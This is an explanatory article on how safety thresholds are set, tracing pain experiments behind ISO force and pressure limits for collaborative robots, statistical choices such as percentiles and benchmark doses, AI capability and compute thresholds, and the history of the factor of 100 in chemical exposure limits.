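# How numerical safety thresholds are derived, from pain studies to AI risk limits

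## What a safety threshold is and how one is set

A safety threshold is a number at which a rule makes an exposure unacceptable or requires extra precautions. Regulators, standards bodies and companies set thresholds for machine force, chemical levels in food, workers' radiation doses, aircraft failure rates and, in the last few years, the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each threshold is based on both evidence about how harm grows with exposure and a decision about how much harm to allow.

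One example is the limit on the force a robot may exert on a worker's forearm. Industrial robots traditionally worked behind fences, but some now share a workspace with people and will occasionally bump into them or pin an arm against a fixture. When a robot pins a forearm, the force may not exceed 160 newtons, roughly the weight of a 16-kilogram object, and the pressure on the forearm muscle may not exceed 180 newtons per square centimeter. Both limits appear in *Collaborative robot systems* (DGUV, 2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, and in ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) 2016 specification for robots that work beside people. ISO kept the contact limits unchanged in the 2025 edition of its main robot standard, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

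The forearm's force limit (160 N) and pressure limit (180 N/cm²) guard against different effects and rest on different evidence. According to DGUV's notes, the pressure limit comes from an experiment in which 100 volunteers reported when increasing pressure began to hurt. The force limit comes from a review of 180 published sources and marks the onset of injuries too minor for grade 1, the lowest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls the limits from the literature review preliminary because the data behind them are unverified.

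### Effect thresholds and safety limits

An effect threshold is the exposure at which a given effect begins in a person or a population. It is a fact about bodies, machines or anything else that can fail, and people can measure it well or badly. A safety limit is the maximum that a rule or policy allows. People choose this limit and may set it above, at or below the effect threshold.

A measured threshold and a limit set by a rule are easy to confuse, partly because both are called "thresholds" and partly because committees often copy a measured value straight into a rule. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as the transition from a rising sense of pressure to a first sense of pain, and adds that it differs between people and, in one person, from one time to another. The pressure at which a forearm starts to hurt is therefore a range, and whoever writes the limit has to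 choose a number from it. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) states that the specific pressure values for the standards "were selected from the data distribution".

The selected value was the third quartile, the pressure by which about three quarters of the volunteers had reported pain. If the volunteers resemble the workforce, a worker whose forearm meets exactly the permitted pressure will probably feel some pain. Few people would guess this from hearing that the limit "is the pain threshold". The limit may still be quite defensible, because the pain is slight and Behrens and colleagues found in initial tests on arms and legs that the forces that cause pain are well below those that injure.

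New measurements do not automatically change a limit. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that pain began at values below the ISO limits, while the worst pain that volunteers would bear occurred at values above them. ISO still kept its limits the same in 2025. A limit can also change when human bodies do not. ISO (2016) noted that it expected its force-limiting values to evolve in future editions, though it presumably did not expect human bodies to change.

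Whether a threshold has legal force is a separate decision that pain studies cannot settle. ISO (2025) places the table of contact limits in an annex labeled "informative", which means it is guidance, not a requirement. But according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed the standard itself as a harmonized standard under the Machinery Directive on September 7, 2026. A manufacturer who applies it may therefore presume that its product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

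### Five steps from harm to limit

Fields differ in their vocabulary, but most limits make sense as the outcome of five steps:

1. Choose an endpoint, meaning the effect to prevent. For a robot this might be the onset of pain, a bruise or a fracture; for a chemical, liver damage; for radiation, a fatal cancer.
2. Measure how the endpoint varies with exposure. The result is a dose-response curve, the relation between the size of an exposure and how many people it affects, or how badly.
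3. Pick a point on the curve. Toxicologists call it the point of departure, because the calculation of the limit starts there.
4. Adjust for what the study could not show. The subjects may have been rats, or healthy adults, or people whom the researchers followed for a month when the exposure lasts a working life.
5. Decide what remaining risk is acceptable.

Only step 2 is fully empirical, and even there somebody chose the subjects, the doses and the instrument. Step 1 is a judgement. Zanella and colleagues ask whether safety should mean preventing injury or, more broadly, avoiding pain and discomfort, and no experiment can answer that. Toxicologists must also choose which effect to prevent, and they have more candidates. For the method that the European Food Safety Authority prescribes for its own assessments, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More,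 Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) states that statistics alone should not determine the critical effect, and that its biological relevance to people is key.

Steps 3 and 4 rest partly on data and partly on judgment or convention. Statistics can be used to locate any point on a curve, but not to decide which point should matter. Adjustments are sometimes based on data and sometimes only on convention. They usually make a limit stricter, as when an assessor divides the point of departure by an uncertainty factor, a number that allows for gaps in the study. They can also loosen it. DGUV's table doubles the forearm limits for a brief impact in which the arm is free to move away, because earlier studies suggested a multiplier of at least two. It allows no multiplier for the skull, forehead or face.

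Step 5 is another judgement. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI break it into trade-offs that recur in every field: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both.

The steps do not always come in this order, and step 5 is often done implicitly as part of step 3. A committee that sets the limit at the third quartile of pain thresholds has accepted that most people will feel slight pain at that limit, even if it never discussed the choice in those terms.

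Official accounts of risk assessment usually divide the work differently. A European Commission glossary lists four stages: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization. That scheme is suited to assessing how dangerous a particular situation is, so it includes an estimate of the exposure people actually receive. The five steps are more useful for tracing how a number got into a rule, and they separate the choices from the measurements.

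### A worked example with ten people

Suppose a laboratory presses a plunger against the forearms of ten people, slowly raises the pressure, and records the pressure at which each person first reports slight pain. The results, which are invented, are 60, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 140, 150, 170 and 200 newtons per square centimeter.

The endpoint is the onset of pain. The dose-response curve shows how many people have reported pain by each pressure: nobody at 50, four at 100, eight at 150 and all ten at 200.

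A percentile is a position in a ranked list. Half of the results fall below the median, or 50th percentile, which here is 115, midway between the fifth and sixth results. The third quartile is the 75th percentile. Ten results do not divide evenly at that position, so a common rule takes the eighth, which is 150. A limit set at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds protects only about 25 percent of people from pain, because the rest have thresholds at or below the limit.

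A more cautious regulator might want the pressure at which only one person in ten feels pain. To find it, a statistician fits a smooth curve to the data. The ten results have a mean of 122 and a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 43.2. If pain thresholds follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the 10 percent point lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean:

122 − 1.28 × 43.2 ≈ 67

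This is a benchmark dose, the dose at which a fitted curve predicts a chosen small increase in an effect.

Ten people are very few, though, and another ten would have given a different curve. A confidence bound allows for that. The statistician uses a method that, over many repeated samples, would put the bound on the cautious side of the true value 95 times in 100. For the 10 percent point and a sample of ten, standard tables replace the 1.28 with 2.355:

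122 − 2.355 × 43.2 ≈ 20

With a hundred people and the same mean and spread, the multiplier would be 1.527 and the bound about 56. The bound is higher because the extra ninety volunteers remove much of the uncertainty about where the curve lies, not because people's forearms are tougher.

More and colleagues recommend the lower bound of the benchmark dose (BMDL) as the usual point of departure, which they call the "reference point". Their current method assigns probabilities to the unknown dose itself, so statisticians call the bound "credible" rather than "confidence", but it serves the same purpose.

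An older method, which needs no curve, uses the highest tested dose at which a study found no significant harm, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Suppose the laboratory had used three separate groups of ten people, and four reported pain in the group pressed at 100, eight in the group pressed at 150, and none in the group that was not pressed. Fisher's exact test, a standard check on whether chance could explain a difference between small groups, gives about a 9 percent probability of a gap at least as unusual as four against none if pressing at 100 made no difference. That is above the customary cutoff of 5 percent, so the difference is not statistically significant. On the statistics alone, 100 would be the NOAEL, even though four of the ten people pressed at that level reported pain.

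A sensible assessor would probably reject that conclusion, and More and colleagues stress that identifying a NOAEL involves expert judgement. But they also report that, across a number of studies, the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10 percent for yes-or-no outcomes, so the weakness is real. Small studies also tend to produce higher NOAELs, because they are more likely to miss effects. The lower bound on a benchmark dose tends to fall when data are limited, which makes it more cautious.

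That leaves the adjustment. If the ten volunteers were all young and healthy, a regulator who worries about older workers might divide the lower bound of 20 by an uncertainty factor of 2. The same ten results can then yield any of these limits:

| Choice | Limit (N/cm²) | Volunteers in pain at or below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Third quartile | 150 | 8 of 10 |
| Median | 115 | 5 of 10 |
| Benchmark dose for a 10 percent effect | 67 | 1 of 10 |
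| Lower confidence bound on that dose | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Lower bound divided by 2 | 10 | 0 of 10 |

The strictest limit is a fifteenth of the loosest. More volunteers would narrow the gap by raising the lower bound, but would not close it, because the limits also differ in how many people may feel pain. Choosing a limit requires judging how much an occasional slight pain matters and what would have to be given up to prevent it. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot could trivially meet the standards if its owner kept it switched off.

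### The three kinds of AI threshold

AI developers and governments have borrowed the term "threshold" for three different quantities. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has committed to strengthen safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability and severity of harm. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, at which legal or policy duties begin.

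*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, cites the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen as an example of a dangerous capability. Koessler and colleagues suggest this wording for a risk threshold: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. The compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵ operations. Crossing a capability or compute threshold usually brings further duties or safeguards rather than a ban, so these numbers are triggers more than limits in the sense of the forearm table.

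Two of the three are also proxies. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute as a very imperfect one that is easy to measure early in development. Proxies are common in safety engineering. A robot's controller cannot sense a worker's pain, so engineers cap the robot's speed instead. They calculate the cap from the permitted force, using a simple model of two masses and a spring. AI developers can count the operations in a training run quite easily, but they have no such formula for converting that count into a probability of harm.

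## Pain experiments behind force limits for collaborative robots

Two German studies, each with about a hundred volunteers, supply much of the evidence on how hard a robot can press on a person before it hurts. The University Medical Center in Mainz ran the first, which is the source of ISO's pressure limits. The Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg ran the second, partly to replace ISO's preliminary force limits, and its researchers came to doubt the Mainz pressures as well.

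### The Mainz experiment

The Mainz group reviewed the literature in 2010 and found no systematic, standardized measurements of pressure pain across the human body. The German accident insurers then paid for a study to make such measurements. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) describes tests on 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metalworking firms. The group chose 29 sites between the forehead and the calf, with advice from the robot experts on a German standards committee. It excluded the eyes and larynx because testing them was too risky, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

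The instrument was an algometer, a machine that pushes a plunger against the body and records the force. The plunger was a square about 14 millimeters across with rounded edges and corners. Its force rose by 5 newtons per second, except at the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck muscle, where it rose by 2. The volunteer pressed a button when they first felt pain, and the plunger withdrew. Each person went through this three times at every site, usually over two days.

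A thin film on the plunger, with 184 sensor cells, recorded how the pressure varied across the contact. In an earlier version, the researchers had laid a loose film over a round plunger. The film creased, and the volunteers felt the creases as sharp points and reported pain too early. Gluing a new film to a square plunger prevented the creases but left the four corners without sensors.

Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the forearm muscle, the most sensitive volunteer reported pain at 8 newtons and the least sensitive at 101, with a median of 30. On the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons, and the middle 80 percent of people fell between 9 and 26. Very little of this spread came from measurement error. When the researchers retested some volunteers about a week later, differences between people accounted for 92 to 95 percent of the variance in average force thresholds.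 Women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's, while age had little effect. Metalworkers tended to have higher thresholds than other people, though the difference was statistically clear at only a few sites.

The researchers also inspected the skin after every press, because hardly anyone had checked whether pressure at the pain threshold causes injury. In 12,047 measurements they saw 173 cases of reddening, 12 slight abrasions and 16 small bruises. The bruises occurred in ten people, mostly women, on the pelvis, thigh or calf. No bruise appeared after just one press at a site, so Muttray and colleagues attributed the bruises to repeated pressing. They concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for a single clamping of a healthy person, provided the force does not exceed that person's own threshold. A single limit for a whole workforce cannot meet that condition for everyone.

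### The Fraunhofer experiments

The Mainz plunger imitated accidents in which a fairly narrow, hard part of a robot slowly squeezes somebody. Robots also strike people, often with broad or padded surfaces. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report three studies that covered these cases between 2015 and 2019, with 112 people in five groups and about 29,000 individual results.

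To test clamping, the team used an algometer from the same insurers' institute that had built the Mainz machine, but an operator drove this one with a crank. To test impacts, the team built a pendulum. The operator swung a mass of roughly 6 or 16 kilograms into a strapped-down body part, caught it on the rebound, and released it again from slightly higher each time until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so they would not tense their muscles before the impact.

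A pendulum impact can't be stopped partway through, so the test shows only that a person's pain threshold lies between the last two impacts. The team recorded the midpoint as the threshold. For example, if an impact of 140 newtons did not hurt but the next, at 150 newtons, did, they recorded 145 newtons.

The team used two contact bodies, a metal copy of the square Mainz plunger and a foam-covered disc 30 millimeters wide. On the forearm muscle, the median clamping force at which people reported pain was 35 newtons with the metal plunger and 76 with the foam disc. For impacts, the medians were 89 and 130 newtons. Behrens and Pliske attribute the effect of contact area to the spinal cord, which adds up signals from pain-sensing nerve endings and passes them on only when the total is large enough. A few strong signals from under a hard edge or many weak ones from a broad contact can reach that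 total.

This is why the rules contain both a pressure limit and a force limit. The pressure limit is stricter for small contact areas, where the permitted force grows with the area until it reaches the force limit. ISO's clamping limits for the forearm are 180 newtons per square centimeter and 160 newtons, so if the pressure is even, the force limit is stricter above 160 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.9 square centimeters. Pressure is rarely even in practice, which is one reason engineers have to check both limits.

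None of the Fraunhofer volunteers suffered even a slight injury. However, the volunteers were healthy, and the physicians advising the team had ruled out testing the neck muscle, one of ISO's 29 body sites.

### From many thresholds to one limit

To turn its results into limits, the Fraunhofer team fitted a curve to the thresholds at each site. It tried several shapes that injury researchers commonly use and found that the log-logistic distribution fitted best in most cases. This is an S-shaped curve in which the logarithm of the force, and not the force itself, spreads evenly around the median. It can be written as:

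ln F = β₀ + β₁x + α ln(q / (1 − q))

Here F is the force at which a share q of the group has reported pain, and x is the proportion of men. The number β₀ fixes the median for women, β₁ gives the amount by which men's thresholds are higher, and α describes how widely people differ. For a forearm muscle clamped by the foam disc, the team estimated β₀ = 4.14, β₁ = 0.25 and α = 0.26. It assumed a workforce that is 70 percent male. The 75th percentile is then:

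ln F = 4.14 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.26 × ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 4.60

which gives a force of about 99 newtons. With only 40 people behind the curve, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 85 to 116. Other values of q give other limits from the same data:

| Share of people who feel pain | Clamping force on the forearm (N) |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 35 |
| 10 percent | 42 |
| 50 percent | 75 |
| 75 percent | 99 |
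| 95 percent | 161 |

ISO used the 75 percent row to set its pressure limits, and the Fraunhofer team followed ISO so that its own values would fit into the same table. A toxicologist would probably start from something like the 10 percent row, which corresponds to a benchmark dose. The values in the two rows differ by a factor of more than two.

It is hard to find a reason for choosing the 75th percentile in particular. Muttray and colleagues supplied several percentiles and wrote that the choice belonged to the ISO committee, whose work they did not want to pre-empt. Behrens and Pliske give no justification for the 75th percentile when they report it as the rule in ISO/TS 15066 and in the insurers' own information sheet. The argument that the pain is slight and well short of injury would support the 60th or the 90th percentile about as well.

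The limit also depends on the mix of men and women in the workforce. At the same percentile, the model gives 84 newtons for an all-female group and 107 for an all-male one. The model implies that about 85 percent of women and 69 percent of men would feel pain at 99 newtons, the limit for a mixed group. The evidence for a sex difference in this test was weak (p = 0.10), but the team kept sex in the model because the difference was statistically significant in two of the four kinds of test on the forearm muscle.

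### The pressures that did not replicate

The Fraunhofer researchers wanted to be sure that their methods gave results comparable with those from Mainz, so they clamped a control group of 11 people with the same square plunger. The forces agreed fairly well. The pressures did not, as the medians for a few sites show:

| Site | Force, Mainz (N) | Force, Fraunhofer (N) | Peak pressure, Mainz (N/cm²) | Peak pressure, Fraunhofer (N/cm²) |
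|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 38 | 32 | 95 | 64 |
| Chewing muscle | 15 | 14 | 66 | 26 |
| Abdominal muscle | 27 | 19 | 84 | 25 |
| Forearm muscle | 30 | 35 | 120 | 35 |
| Back of the hand | 44 | 36 | 141 | 135 |
| Shin | 48 | 45 | 136 | 92 |

At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures averaged about 2.8 times the Fraunhofer ones. The gap was widest over soft tissue. On the abdomen, the Mainz value was nearly seven times the Fraunhofer value (335 versus 49 newtons per square centimeter), while on the pelvic bone it was slightly lower.

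A sample of eleven people is too small to estimate a percentile precisely, but that does not explain a gap of this size. For the forearm muscle, the Fraunhofer estimate of the 75th percentile was 52 newtons per square centimeter, with a confidence interval from 34 to 80. ISO's limit of 180, rounded from the Mainz third quartile of 181, is far above that interval. It is also unlikely that people in Magdeburg are more sensitive, because then the forces should have differed as much as the pressures.

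The remaining difference between the laboratories is how they measured pressure, especially at the corners of the plunger, where neither had sensors. The Mainz group extrapolated the rise in pressure along the plunger's contours into the corner, so the estimated peak could exceed anything the film had recorded. It also multiplied readings from the rounded edge by as much as 3.88 to correct for sideways forces, then rescaled everything to match the total force on the algometer. The Fraunhofer team interpolated between the readings on either side of the gap before a similar rescaling, and acknowledged that its method tends to produce lower peaks. It began a computer simulation to find out how force is distributed in the corners, but did not have the budget to finish it.

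The Mainz researchers knew that their pressure measurements were less reliable than their force measurements. When the examiner changed, the share of variance in pressure due to real differences between people fell to 19 percent on the thigh and 24 percent on the forehead and calf. Muttray and colleagues had asked for sensors in the corners, but this was technically impossible at the time. They considered the pressure measurements reliable enough to set limits for groups but not to judge individuals.

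A third laboratory, in South Korea, published results in 2019. Park and colleagues tested 90 men at 15 body sites with the same kind of plunger. At the 90th percentile, the pressures they measured averaged about 1.2 times what the Fraunhofer model predicts for an all-male group. Results at individual sites still differed from the model by as much as a factor of two, in both directions, but there was no general gap like the one in the Mainz results.

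The Fraunhofer team's further argument is less convincing because it assumes that soft tissue spreads the load evenly. The team reasoned that if at least one square centimeter of the plunger had carried the Mainz pressure of 335 newtons per square centimeter on the abdomen, the total force would have been at least 335 newtons, whereas the Mainz algometer recorded a few tens of newtons. But the Mainz group found that most of the force passed through the corners and edges. At that pressure, a peak covering a single sensor cell, about one square millimeter, would need only 3.5 newtons.

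Comparing the Mainz clamping pressures with the Fraunhofer impact pressures gives a better reason for doubt. At 19 of the 29 sites, the limit for a brief impact is lower than the limit for slow clamping. This contradicts the finding that people tolerate more in a short contact, which the Fraunhofer tests confirmed for force at every site they covered. When both sets of pressures come from Fraunhofer, the impact limit is higher at every site. The comparison cannot prove which laboratory is right about the corners, but it does mean that a standard should not mix the two laboratories' pressures.

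The Mainz pressures are probably too high for soft parts of the body, but how much too high will remain uncertain until somebody measures the corners. Behrens and Pliske went further, writing that they did not believe the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds and strongly recommending their own values for future standards. These would cut the clamping limit from 110 to 30 newtons per square centimeter at the chewing muscle and from 250 to 80 at the thigh, but only from 190 to 180 on the back of the non-dominant hand.

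### Limits from the literature, and the neck

A different weakness of ISO's force limits is that they come from the literature. The committee relied on it because, as Behrens and Pliske explain, no complete set of verified values existed when it published ISO/TS 15066. The Mainz forces could not supply the missing values because they apply only to a small plunger.

The older literature was mostly about injury. According to Muttray and colleagues, the insurers' earlier guidance aimed to prevent bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton, and could serve only as orientation because so little was known. It is therefore unsurprising that some of ISO's force limits are well above the onset of pain. The forearm limit of 160 newtons is almost exactly the force at which the Fraunhofer model predicts pain in 95 percent of people. For the back of the hand, the model predicts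 pain in about 72 percent of people at ISO's limit of 140 newtons, which is close to the percentile used for the pressure limits. The force limits therefore give the hand and the forearm quite different protection from pain, which seems unlikely to have been intended.

For most of the body, ISO sets the limits for brief impacts at twice the clamping limits, which is similarly rough. In the Fraunhofer results for blunt contacts, the ratio of the impact limit to the clamping limit ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the site, and was 1.7 at the forearm muscle. A factor of two is a reasonable round number, but it allows too much force at some sites and is too strict at others.

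The neck is the hardest site to set a limit for. The Mainz group clamped the neck muscle slowly and found a median threshold of 17 newtons. The physicians in Magdeburg refused to allow any neck tests, because nerve tracts that control vital functions run close to the muscle and a blow might make a volunteer lose consciousness and fall. The Fraunhofer team therefore had to estimate its neck values from other sites, using two methods.

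In 2019, Behrens and Pliske noted that the Mainz force thresholds for the neck muscle were about 1.1 times those for the chewing muscle, and scaled up the chewing-muscle limits by that ratio to get neck clamping limits of 60 newtons and 30 newtons per square centimeter. In a later analysis, the team instead scaled up the temple limits by 1.2 and got 70 newtons and 60 newtons per square centimeter. The pressure limit doubled, though the team had taken no new measurements on the neck. ISO's force limit for the neck is 150 newtons, more than twice either estimate.

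### How a force limit becomes a speed limit

The model of two masses and a spring that engineers use to turn a force limit into a speed cap comes from ISO/TS 15066. One mass is the robot, the other is the body part, and the spring is the flesh. If all the energy of their relative motion goes into compressing the spring, then:

½μv² = F² / (2k), and so v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the speed at contact, F the permitted force and k the stiffness of the spring. The reduced mass μ is given by 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot. In the specification, m_robot is the mass of the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts.

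Take a robot with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load, which gives an effective mass of 12 kilograms, and suppose that it hits a worker's hand. ISO/TS 15066 assigns the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter, or 75,000 newtons per meter. The reduced mass is about 0.571 kilograms. The clamping limit for the hand is 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 for a brief impact:

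v = 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 meters per second

That is about walking pace. A heavier robot would hardly change the permitted speed, because a free hand is so light that it gets knocked away. Doubling the robot's effective mass to 24 kilograms lowers it only to 1.34 meters per second.

If a fixture traps the hand and holds it still, the hand behaves as though it had infinite mass, so μ rises to the robot's full 12 kilograms. The permitted force also drops back to 140 newtons. The same model then gives a maximum speed of about 0.15 meters per second, assuming the robot doesn't brake. This is why designers put so much effort into removing places where a robot could pin somebody.

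Speed is proportional to force in this formula, so any error in the force limit produces the same percentage error in the speed. For the forearm, with an effective mass of 2 kilograms and a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimeter, ISO's impact limit of 320 newtons would let the same robot move at 1.22 meters per second, while the Fraunhofer team's proposed limit of 170 newtons would allow 0.65 meters per second. Where a narrow part of the robot might make contact, the engineer replaces F with the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, so any error in the disputed Mainz pressures would affect the speed in the same way.

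The spring is also an idealization, since real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some of the energy. The Fraunhofer team used the same linear model to plan its pendulum tests, and called it a considerable simplification that still gives good estimates.

### Is the onset of pain too strict a limit?

Pain-onset limits make robots slower and therefore less productive, and the Fraunhofer team itself asked whether the limits are too conservative to justify the lost productivity. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling from blunt contact starts at about three times the force that causes pain. If the limits were set to prevent injury rather than pain, the formula above would allow robots to move up to three times as fast. The team called for the field to discuss adding somewhat more severe effects, such as the onset of injury, to future standards, but did not recommend the change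 outright.

The factor of three gives sensitive people less protection than it suggests, because it compares injury with pain, while the limit is set at the 75th percentile of a group's pain thresholds. Somebody at the 5th percentile feels pain at 35 newtons on the forearm, so a limit of 99 newtons is already 2.8 times that person's threshold. If everyone bruised at exactly three times their own pain threshold, which is a rough guess, the Fraunhofer model implies that a force of 99 newtons would bruise about 4 percent of people, and ISO's current limit of 160 newtons about 21 percent. Nobody has shown that bruising is so closely related to pain, and the true figures could be much lower. In 2022 the team knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in more than one person.

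The bruises in the Mainz study are another reason for caution. One 65-year-old woman bruised at the pelvis after two presses, the first of 14 newtons and the second of 19. The third quartile of the study's force thresholds at that site was 52 newtons. Her case was exceptional, and a robot is unlikely to clamp the same spot twice in quick succession, but it shows that a sensitive person can bruise at forces well below the figure that represents the group.

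The volunteers were also healthier than a real workforce. The Mainz group excluded people with clotting disorders, nerve disease, chronic pain, skin disease or weakened bones, and anyone who took blood thinners or painkillers. Factories employ such people, and Muttray and colleagues warned that the results do not readily transfer to them.

Some people declined to take part because they were afraid of pain, which probably raised the measured thresholds. The Mainz group considered this acceptable, reasoning that workers who share a space with robots are also likely to be less anxious. That may be true of people who choose such work, but it is less obviously true of workers whose employer installs a robot at the next bench.

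Another objection is that pain is a subjective report, so a limit in newtons looks more objective than it is. Muttray and colleagues themselves describe the physical units as surrogates for human sensations. Mood and attention can shift a threshold, and nobody can check whether a volunteer pressed the button at the right moment. But researchers can measure the onset of pain at almost every body site in living people without harming them, which they cannot do for fractures or concussion. Studies on cadavers and animals mostly use loads far above what a limit for robots would permit.

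The case for raising all the limits is therefore weak for now. There is a better case for measuring injury directly and setting each limit at a low percentile of injury thresholds instead of a high percentile of pain thresholds. Such limits might allow more force than today's at some body sites and less at others.

### The 2025 standard

In 2025, ISO absorbed the specification for collaborative robots into its main robot standard, ISO 10218. It kept the Mainz pressures in the table, although Behrens and Pliske had advised replacing them more than five years earlier.

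The new edition introduced a class of small robots, Class I, that face lighter requirements for their safety functions. A robot qualifies if its arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, moves no faster than 250 millimeters per second and can exert no more than 50 newtons. That force is lower than every force limit in ISO's table, the smallest of which is 65 newtons for the face, but this does not guarantee that such a robot cannot hurt anybody.

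The pain studies do not support that conclusion. In Mainz, the median threshold was below 50 newtons at 21 of the 29 sites, and only 15 newtons at the chewing muscle. Contact area explains part of this, since the Mainz plunger was small and hard, and a broad surface would hurt less at the same force. But even with the Fraunhofer foam disc, the median clamping threshold was only 22 newtons at the chewing muscle, 33 at the base of the neck, 36 at the temple and abdomen, and 45 at the chest muscle. A force of 50 newtons through a padded surface can therefore still hurt a healthy adult, although it is very unlikely to cause injury and the low speed gives people time to move away.

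ISO began another project, ISO 15066-1, in June 2025. If ISO reconsiders the contact limits in that project, the Fraunhofer values are the obvious candidates to replace them. Repeating the clamping tests first, with sensors in the corners of the plunger, would help.

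## Animal experiments behind chemical exposure limits

Most limits on chemicals in food start from experiments on rats and mice, because researchers cannot ethically feed people a suspect chemical until their livers fail. Somebody must then decide how much more sensitive people may be than the animals. The pain studies did not have this problem, because researchers could test people directly by pressing on a volunteer's arm until it started to hurt.

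### From a feeding study to a daily limit

In the classic method, a laboratory feeds groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical, often for months or years, and gives another group none. Pathologists then examine the animals for damage. Each kind of damage has its own no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), and the assessor normally uses the lowest one.

EXTOXNET's *Dose-Response Assessment*, a teaching page from a university toxicology service, gives a hypothetical example. Animals show no effects at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, liver damage at 1,000, and more kinds of harm at 2,000. Dividing the no-effect dose by the usual factor of 100 gives a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram per day, or 70 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. The limit would be the same whether liver damage began at 110 milligrams per kilogram or at 990. If even the lowest dose tested causes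 harm, assessors typically divide it by a further 10.

Regulators call the result an acceptable daily intake when the chemical is an additive or a pesticide, and a tolerable daily intake when it is a contaminant. The World Health Organization (WHO) defined the acceptable intake as a daily dose that appears, based on the facts known at the time, to carry no "appreciable risk" over a lifetime. It did not put a number on "appreciable". Regulators do not use this method for many carcinogens, for which they assume that no dose is entirely safe.

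### Where the factor of 100 came from

Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. According to EXTOXNET, they suggested that species usually differ in sensitivity by a factor of two or three, and that sensitive people differ from the average person by at most about a factor of ten. Multiplying these gives 20 to 30, so 100 left a further margin of three to five.

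Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) report in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* that an international expert committee on food additives adopted the factor in June 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary", while calling it arbitrary. The committee gave five reasons for such a margin, without attaching a number to any of them: species differ, a few test animals must stand in for a large population, people have more kinds of illness than laboratory animals, nobody knows exactly how much of an additive people eat, and additives might reinforce one another.

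The now familiar explanation of the factor of 100, as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences between people, dates from the 1970s and early 1980s. By 1981 the reasons given for the factor had fallen from five to two, but its value had not changed. That year a sister committee on pesticides considered whether mixtures required a change in method and decided that they did not, because any chemical in food might interact with any other and there were very few data.

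Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, suspected that 100 had caught on because regulators needed a workable number and it seemed prudent. Crump added that the fact that people have ten fingers "undoubtedly played a role".

### What later data showed about the two tens

In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of 10 into two parts. The first covers how much of a chemical the body absorbs and how fast it breaks the chemical down and gets rid of it. The second covers how strongly the tissues react to a given amount. Renwick proposed 4 for the first part and 2.5 for the second, which multiply to 10. The split lets an assessor who has measured one of the parts for a particular chemical replace the default with the measurement.

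The data behind these values were thin. For differences in absorption between people, Renwick had results for seven substances, an artificial sweetener and six drugs, in healthy adults. For five of the seven, the standard deviation was at most 80 percent of the mean. If people follow a normal distribution, 99 percent of them then fall below

1 + 2.33 × 0.8 ≈ 2.9

times the mean. Renwick raised this to 4 because the studies were small.

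A normal distribution is an odd choice for such data, since a standard deviation of 80 percent of the mean implies that about one person in ten has a negative value. A log-normal distribution, which cannot go below zero, puts the 99th percentile at 4.0 times the mean, or 5.1 times the median. A factor of 4 is therefore roughly right for healthy adults and a substance of this kind, but it leaves no margin. It is too low for substances whose values vary more between people, as they did for two of Renwick's seven.

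The other parts had weaker support. Renwick conceded that the limited data on species differences would justify a full factor of 10 for absorption alone. The 2.5 for people's sensitivity came from the immediate effects of drugs on healthy adults, and the data suggested a higher value. Martin and colleagues report that Renwick chose values that fitted the existing factor of 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". In 1994 the International Programme on Chemical Safety, a body linked to the WHO, adopted the split but divided the factor for people into two equal factors of 3.2.

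Many risk assessors regard the factor of 100 as very cautious because it multiplies several factors that each seem cautious. They reason that few chemicals will be at the extreme on all of them. Martin and colleagues reply that the individual factors were never worst cases. Renwick called them adequate and estimated that the right overall factor could range from 1.2 to 7,500. Renwick and others later accepted that the default factor would not protect newborns from chemicals that a particular liver enzyme breaks down. They recommended deriving the factor from healthy young adults and protecting sensitive groups by other means.

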